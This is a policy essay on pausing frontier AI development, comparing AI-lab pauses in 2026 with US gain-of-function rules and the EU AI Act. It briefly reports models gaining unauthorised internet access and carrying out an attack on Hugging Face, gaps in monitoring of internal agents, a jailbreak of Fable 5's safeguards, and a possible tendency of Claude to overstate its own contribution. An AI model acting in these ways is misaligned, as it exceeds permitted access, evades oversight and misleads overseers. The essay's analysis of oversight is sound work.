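### Why stopping the weight updates was not enough

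The incidents happened while models were acting, and a model that can run code and reach a network can do damage whether or not its attempts are later used to update its weights. The model that gained internet access in September was in a training run, but it could have done the same in an evaluation, where nothing is updated. Pausing RL alone therefore gave OpenAI little protection, and in September it also stopped evaluation and other inference with tools.

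Research settings are also riskier than customer products in some respects. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. The company also claims, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, a government could let customers keep using released models while restricting what developers did with unreleased ones. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, and a company losing money during a pause has a strong incentive to find its commercial service safe.

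A law based on the September pause would have to define terms that OpenAI could leave vague. "Tool-use (defined broadly)" might include a calculator, a search engine or another copy of the same model. OpenAI's engineers could ask a manager what counted, but a company facing prosecution would want a list. "Most capable models" is just as hard to define. OpenAI's August rules required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models, was trained or evaluated with tools. A regulator could also choose a reference model, but it would need a public test to compare every company's models with it.

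### When permitted inference is research

Letting existing models run would also let developers keep using them for a growing share of their research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is a level on the company's own scale, and people still supervise the work.

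This figure is weak evidence of how fast research is going. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a tendency in Claude to overstate its own contribution could raise the number, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it. The figure also measures a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If Claude's 26 percent were a share of researchers' time and Claude's part took no time at all, the same research would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up, but that finding may already be out of date. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (November 2026) refers to a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly.

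OpenAI made a comparable claim in September. It announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

Under a training ban that allowed inference, a company could keep using its released models to propose new training methods, write the code for them and look for errors in old experiments. It could store the results and use them when the pause ended, so the first models trained afterwards might be much stronger than the last ones trained before it. The ban would still slow this work, because most ideas about training need a training run to test them. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many experiments the law allowed.

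Finding such research would mean examining what people asked the models to do, and OpenAI's new security monitoring gives an idea of the resources required. Automated investigators check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of violations such as unauthorised access or data theft, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. A similar system could look for work on forbidden training methods, but that is probably harder to recognise than an attack. A government would also have to require companies to share the results with it.

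### Who could check the pauses

Nearly everything the public knows about the scope of these pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI decided what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. It announced the two-week pause apparently after it had ended, and described the October restart three weeks after it happened. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, but this gave the government no way to check what the company told it.

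Two outside researchers were inside OpenAI at about the time of the first pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive material. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

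That last condition was a step backwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to rely on a censored report.

The pilot tested OpenAI's monitoring, not whether anything had stopped. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers estimated only 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The estimate describes the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it since. At that time, the company would have had trouble proving that all its agents had stopped, because its monitoring was not set up to cover all of them. OpenAI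 says it has fixed the flaws the researchers found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

A separate team of three, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One reader of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, commented that it should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse the team access in future. The comment describes the terms fairly, but it does not show that OpenAI changed any finding.

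### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge that month. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this access. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, too late to catch dangers that arise during development, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports its case.

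Embedded evaluators could also help verify a pause. With an employee's access, they could look at a cluster's job schedule, ask why a supposedly suspended run was still using chips, and hear from staff if a project had continued under another name.

By December, Anthropic had gone further towards keeping its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biological risk specialists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and has conceded that pooled or government funding would be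 better.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors can receive source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

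These terms give Apollo less access than an employee has. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

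METR's assignment is the most useful of the four for checking a pause, because its staff will be studying OpenAI's largest RL run and should notice if it stopped. OpenAI held back this kind of work in August. The restrictions on interviews and messages matter more for finding undeclared work. The published terms also give no assessor the power to halt a run. OpenAI's rules of 18 November require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, but only the company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review those decisions.

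A court might obtain more evidence than the assessors can. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, whether or not OpenAI has approved them for interview.

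## The US pause on gain-of-function research: deciding which experiments count

The article on research in MIRI's draft treaty would require officials to judge AI experiments by what they might lead to. The US government has been trying to judge experiments on viruses in this way for more than a decade.

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make a virus or other pathogen deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new hosts, usually to learn how it might evolve or to develop defences against it.

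The dispute began in 2011 with two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. Scientists had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in flu research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that a federal advisory board first recommended that the journals remove some details, then reversed itself, and that leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days but stopped for about a year.

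In 2014, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These incidents prompted the White House to pause funding for some gain-of-function research on 17 October, although none of them involved such research.

### What the pause covered

The government would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. The announcement by the U.S. Government (2014) excluded tests on natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. In answers to common questions a month later, the U.S. Government (2014) also excluded computer modelling and work on isolated genes that could not produce an infectious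 virus. Surveillance of circulating flu could continue on the same condition as tests on natural viruses.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" left open how likely the result had to be and who should judge this. The rule also set no minimum size for the enhancement, so a slight gain in transmissibility counted as much as a large one. It covered every influenza virus, including seasonal strains, and applied to enhancement in any mammal. The rule could therefore restrict research meant to protect people. For example, MERS does not make ordinary mice ill, so researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus until it does. The adapted virus meets the rule's criterion because it is more harmful to a mammal, even if it is no more dangerous to people.

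Even the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described the rule differently from its official wording. Its report *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* presented the pause as applying to projects intended to enhance a virus. Scientists who expected a stronger virus only as a by-product could have carried on under that test, but the official wording barred them from new funding.

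### Which projects stopped

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. It wrote to the lead scientists and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their work, then went through the experimental details with them. Funding agencies decided doubtful cases one at a time. Projects already under way had to stop if they were funded by contract, but the pause was voluntary for those funded by grant.

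A project could resume if the agency concluded that its experiments fell outside the definition. Otherwise it needed an exception, which the head of the funding agency could grant by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because even valuable research did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy. Press reports at the end of the pause gave a final total of 21 affected projects, ten of which NIH had allowed to resume. The 2014 documents did not require agencies to publish their exceptions or the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials applied the test.

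Those documents also did not provide for inspections. NIH relied on what scientists told it about their work, and its main sanction was to withhold money. These measures may have been enough for a university laboratory that depended on NIH grants and published its results, but they would have done little to uncover a project whose leader wanted to hide it.

### Private, foreign and classified work

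Because the pause was a condition on federal spending, the White House could impose it without waiting for Congress. It therefore did not bind privately funded American laboratories or foreign ones that took no US money. The government could only encourage them to stop. Epstein notes that the executive branch cannot restrict privately funded research unless a statute gives it the authority.

The pause applied to the whole federal government, although only the health department had funded the experiments that started the dispute. A 2012 policy on research that others could misuse had covered only unclassified work, on the reasoning that classification already kept dangerous findings from people who might misuse them. That reasoning does not address accidents, since a virus can escape from a secret laboratory as easily as from an open one. The guidance that set the terms for ending the pause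 in 2017 covered classified research as well. Epstein cautions that the wider coverage does not imply that defence or intelligence agencies were doing such work. The drafters wanted the same rules to apply if an agency ever began.

The public does not know whether any agency granted an exception for a secret project. The head of a defence agency could have approved one alone, on national security grounds, for research the agency itself was funding. Outside bodies might not have found out, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

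### The review that replaced the pause

The government expected to settle on a new policy in less than a year, but its deliberations took more than two years and included two scientific symposia, a risk assessment by a private contractor and a study by the federal advisory board. In January 2017 the White House science office published guidance that let each department lift the pause for itself by setting up a suitable review. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, did so in December 2017. Epstein found that no other department followed, so the pause formally remained in force for the rest of the government, including the Pentagon.

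The new review covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that somebody had enhanced and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. This test was much narrower than the one used for the pause, because it depended on how dangerous the finished virus would be rather than on whether the experiment would make it worse than before. An experiment that made a mild flu strain slightly more contagious could therefore have fallen under the pause but not the review.

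Reviewers from outside the funding agency considered eight criteria. One required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and Epstein regards this as the most important. Without it, scientists could create a threat that would never have arisen naturally and justify the risk by the need to study it. Another required that no safer method could answer the same question.

The guidance also exempted surveillance and vaccine production, even if they created a pathogen that met the definition. The advisory board had listed these activities only as examples of work that would usually fall outside the definition. Exempting work based on its purpose is convenient for public health laboratories, but a virus made while developing a vaccine is as dangerous as the same virus made for another reason.

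In seven years, the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce their risks, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents reported that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the term, so the survey cannot show how much work escaped review. Its results are still hard to reconcile with the department reviewing fewer than one project a year.

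### The Wuhan grant

The best-known dispute about the definition concerns a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there combined the main body of one bat virus with spike proteins, which determine what cells a virus can enter, from other bat viruses. They then tested the resulting viruses in mice that had the human version of the receptor that spike proteins bind to.

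NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover this work, and later decided the same about the 2017 review. But it added a condition to the grant requiring the researchers to stop and report it if any of the new viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain.

At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIH's infectious disease institute, firmly denied it. Epstein attributes this part of their dispute to different definitions of the term. Paul meant any experiment that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant an experiment that required the special review. Epstein concludes that NIH was entitled to its decision because the wording required so much judgement. NIH has also said that the viruses in the Wuhan project were too genetically different from the one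 that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. No definitive evidence yet shows whether the pandemic began in a market or a laboratory.

The tenfold limit was much more precise than the general rule, but NIH still depended on the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, to report a breach. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018.

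### The 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, which removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also defined "reasonably anticipated" for the first time. An outcome met the definition if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Epstein approved of most of these changes but criticised the policy for dropping the rule that a pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic.

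The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work on an infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing the hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent.

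These outcomes closely resemble those listed in the 2012 policy, which applied only to 15 named pathogens and toxins. The order dropped the restriction to named agents, so it covered far more research than the 2014 pause, including work on bacteria and on diseases of crops and livestock.

NIH again asked scientists and their institutions to identify which of their own projects were affected. In July 2025, the press reported that dozens of studies had been suspended, some of them on tuberculosis. Researchers often study drug resistance in tuberculosis, a serious medical problem, by growing resistant bacteria. Read literally, the order's wording on resistance covers that work, so whether the order is applied to it depends largely on how officials interpret "significant consequences". A year later, NIH confirmed in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that all the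 projects flagged in 2025 were still on hold.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which now includes work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes. Research that only has the potential to produce one can be funded if a new independent body first checks that it does not fall under the ban.

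The policy uses the 2024 phrase "non-trivial likelihood" to define potential, but it does not define "substantial risk", so whether an experiment is banned or only reviewed can depend on an unspecified probability. A footnote adds that officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm, so they have more discretion than the word "prohibited" implies.

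Enforcement is much stronger than in 2014. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their work is covered, and an official at their institution must certify each application. Every award must make compliance material to payment, so people who lie can face claims for defrauding the government. Violators can lose their current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Scientists who unexpectedly find that they may be doing forbidden research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

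The policy largely does not cover privately funded laboratories. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, but the government can only encourage other institutions to adopt similar controls. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

The text covers the government's own laboratories and contains no exemption for classified projects. Research "critical to national security" can be reviewed within 30 days instead of the usual 90. On paper, this is stricter than the 2014 exception because it shortens the review without waiving it. But the independent body only makes recommendations for the funding agency to consider, and its annual public report must omit anything that might compromise national security. The public may therefore see little of how the rule works in defence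 research.

Purely computational work, including the design of a new pathogen, is still allowed unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a security concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but has not banned funding for it. Epstein had warned that the 2024 policy might miss a pathogen designed from scratch with AI tools. The new wording reduces this gap by covering plans to create an agent as well as plans to modify one.

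Suspended projects cannot resume until the review body exists and agencies have issued their detailed rules. Guidance for research institutions was due by 17 November 2026, but NIH does not appear to have published its version by then. The policy gives departments until mid-January 2027 to issue their own implementation rules, so some projects may be on hold for well over 18 months.

### Too broad and too narrow

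Scientists have disagreed about these rules from the start. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, while many researchers were unsure how to proceed. Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both ferret studies, had argued that year that such work was safe and essential. The rival Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and compared safer methods.

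The 2026 policy has revived the argument. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infectious disease and biosafety experts raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today (2026). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He particularly liked the case-by-case review of borderline work, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

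Both complaints have some support. The mouse-adapted viruses and the tuberculosis studies show that a broad definition can catch useful research, although nobody has measured how much the delays weakened protection against disease. The evidence that a narrow definition misses dangerous work is less direct, because it consists mainly of one ambiguous survey and an implausibly small number of reviews.

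### Judging an experiment before anyone has done it

Some researchers reject the idea of an anticipated result, arguing that if they knew what properties a virus would have, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent an accident has to apply beforehand, so some forecast is unavoidable and the most anyone can do is make it a reasonable one. He is right, but the forecast can still be wrong, and the people who know the most about an experiment are usually the ones who want to do it.

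The main advantage of defining research by its outcome is that the rule can cover threats its drafters did not foresee. In February 2013 the health department created a special review that applied only to H5N1, and officials had to extend it that August after another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China. A rule about transmissibility in general would have applied to both viruses.

Audits can reduce reliance on scientists' own forecasts. Under the 2026 policy, the review body may check up to 25 percent of the declarations that a project is not covered. At 25 percent, a scientist who made one false declaration a year would have about a 68 percent chance of an audit within four years. But the policy sets no minimum rate. The auditor, like the scientist, would also have to predict the result from a written plan.

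A measured limit, such as the tenfold growth rule in the Wuhan grant, avoids much of this argument because a laboratory can measure a virus's growth more reliably than a committee can predict it. However, the laboratory learns that a virus has passed the limit only after it has made the more dangerous virus.

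## The EU AI Act: a binding law that leaves out defence and research

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI when it reaches a customer or is put to practical use, so unlike the US rules on virus experiments, it mostly avoids judging research in advance. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states, including to foreign companies that sell there. It is binding law, but it is not a pause, since developers can start a training run of any size without permission. It has exemptions for both defence and research, which the drafters of a pause would also have to consider.

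The Act distinguishes between an AI model (the trained network) and an AI system (a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot). It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

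### Defence and national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private companies as well as armies and intelligence agencies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a private firm that an intelligence agency hires to identify people in public places in real time. The Act does not apply to that work, although it tightly restricts police use of the same practice.

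A system can move in or out of the exclusion as its use changes. If an army buys a commercial mapping system, the Act doesn't cover the army's use, but the supplier must still comply when it sells the system to civilians. If the army lends a military system to a flood rescue service, even briefly, the Act covers that use. The rescue service must check that the system complies before using it, which may be difficult if the technical details are classified. A supplier that offers one system for both national security and police work must comply from the start. The Commission says that Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, are not exempt.

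Under Article 25, anyone who changes the use of an ordinary system already on the market so that it becomes "high-risk" takes over the provider's legal duties. The high-risk category includes many police uses. The original supplier must provide information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out that kind of change in advance.

### Research before release

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on systems or models before they go on the market or into service. A company may therefore experiment with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that wants to test facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to follow the Act.

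Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Unlike Article 2(8), it continues to apply after the system is in regular use and covers the system's outputs. An AI company might try to claim this exemption for a model that helps design better models. Claude would not qualify, because it serves customers as well as leading part of Anthropic's research. It is less clear whether a model made only for in-house AI research would qualify. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes "product-oriented" research from scientific research, which suggests that a commercial developer would have to rely on Article 2(8). That exemption would end once the company put the model into service for its own staff.

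The Act's outright bans forbid companies to sell, put into service or use certain systems, such as those that infer employees' emotions at work, but allow companies to develop and train them. EU lawmakers kept this approach when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, but its preamble says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The Act therefore does not prohibit the research that MIRI's draft treaty would forbid.

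### One model from training to sale

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, test it for a year, offer it to a European defence ministry and then sell it to businesses. Its first duty would arise before training starts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate the training compute while it is allocating chips and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The notice must include the estimate and how the company calculated it. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a company could in good faith estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and end up using 1.04 × 10^25. It would then have to notify the Commission as soon as it realised.

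The guidelines also settle several questions about what computation to count that the US bill and the draft treaty leave open. All later training by the same developer counts towards the same model, so a run of 9 × 10^24 followed by fine-tuning with 2 × 10^24 would pass the threshold. Computation used to generate private training data counts, even if the developer discards the data. On that principle, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should also count. Repeated calculations that only save memory do not count, and neither do evaluations or exploratory experiments from which only the researchers learn.

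Distillation remains a gap because the student model's total excludes the computation that went into the teacher model. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

The Act gives customers who modify a model much more freedom than the US bill does. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly a thousand H100s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its radiology reports would use far less.

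**During training.** The Commission considers that a model's "lifecycle" starts when the main pre-training run begins, and that the company must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it. The company could answer that Article 2(8) excludes development before release, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or prototyping. This argument has some merit, but it can't be entirely right, because the duty to notify would make little sense if no obligation could arise before release. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would decide any dispute.

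During the year of testing, ordinary laboratory tests need no approval. But if the company's engineers started using the model in work essential to one of its existing products, the Commission could treat the model as already on the market. All the provider's duties would then apply, even if the company had not yet sold the model. Those duties include reporting serious incidents, which the Commission takes to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would arguably count, but a company whose model was still only in testing could dispute that it had to report one.

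If the company delivers a finished system to the defence ministry for defence use alone, Article 2(3) excludes the system. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the model inside it. In the text held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the defence exclusion refers only to "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the sale would put the model on the market and the company would have a provider's duties for it, although the ministry's use would stay exempt. The company could reply that the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and that it would be odd to exempt a system while regulating its most important component. If a court agreed, the Commission could not make any demands about a model that the company supplied only for defence.

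Selling the model to ordinary companies removes this doubt. The provider must now have technical documentation ready for regulators, information for customers who build products with the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The systemic-risk duties also apply. The Commission could examine the same weights the ministry uses, but that would not entitle it to know what the ministry does with them.

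The Commission's inspection powers apply only to providers. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

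These powers apply to a particular company and model, so officials cannot use them to search data centres for undeclared training runs. The Act also gives the Commission no express power to halt a run.

### The argument over "exclusively"

The defence exclusion follows from how the EU and its member states divide power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In Recital 24, lawmakers add that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The Commission first proposed to exclude only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). Negotiators later added national security to the exclusion.

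Critics fear that governments will stretch the term "national security" to cover ordinary policing or border control. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes that the Court of Justice defines national security and public security in very similar terms. Both concern threats to the basic interests of society, but a national security threat must be more serious and either present or foreseeable. A supplier can hardly predict which kind of threat its customer will face. The Act also has no procedure for registering claims to the exclusion, so a regulator might never learn that someone had relied on it.

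Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exclusion conflicts with the court's 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*. The court held that the national security exception in EU privacy law covers only the state's own activities, not duties that a government imposes on private companies. The AI Act exempts both. The conflict may be less serious than she suggests, because the judgment concerned older laws with different wording, and lawmakers can usually decide what a new law covers. Data protection law still applies to many security systems, particularly those that use personal data from private companies.

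The main reply to the fear of relabelling is that the word "exclusively" sets a strict test, because a single civilian use brings a system back under the Act. Relabelling may also be unprofitable, since Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, which would have to maintain a separate version just for them. This is fairly convincing for a company that also wants civilian customers, because its model will have to comply anyway, but much less so for a company with a large defence contract and no plans for civilian sales.

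The defence exemption would be riskier in a pause than it is in the AI Act. Under the Act, a company that moves a defence system to the civilian market can do the missing tests and paperwork before the first civilian use. If a training ban had the same exemption, a company could train a powerful model for the military and later ask to sell it to civilians, and complying at that stage would not undo the training.

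### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in 2024. Its national security clause is broader than the EU's in one way, because it covers activities "related to" protecting national security even if they also serve other purposes. Governments need not apply the treaty to such activities, but they must still comply with international law, including human rights law, when carrying them out. The treaty does not cover national defence. According to Vogiatzoglou, the treaty's explanatory report cites the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. A person harmed by a security agency's AI could therefore still have a human rights claim, but the clause does not give outside inspectors access to the agency's systems. The treaty also exempts research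 on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

The Commission's two sets of guidelines from 2025 are the most detailed official interpretation of these boundaries. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reported that researchers and companies had asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and medical product development. The Commission planned further guidance on the Act during 2026.

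Enforcement has been slow to begin. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. That year it issued procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines. An earlier draft of these rules would have let officials inspect source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the weights, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

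## How the US government stopped a model's use in 2026 and kept its own reviews secret

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use in a single evening by sending the company a letter. The letter restricted who could use the models, which in effect banned their use, but left Anthropic free to train others. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires officials to follow a set procedure to have a model withdrawn.

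Mythos 5 can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards against such use. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

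### Treating access as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department sent the letter confidentially, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

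The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is called a "deemed export", because export law treats it as sending the technology to that person's home country.

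It is doubtful that this theory covers a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, while a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory with enough answers can train a copy of the model, by distillation. But under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The government's position is stronger for employees who handle the model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

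Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress asked in a separate letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

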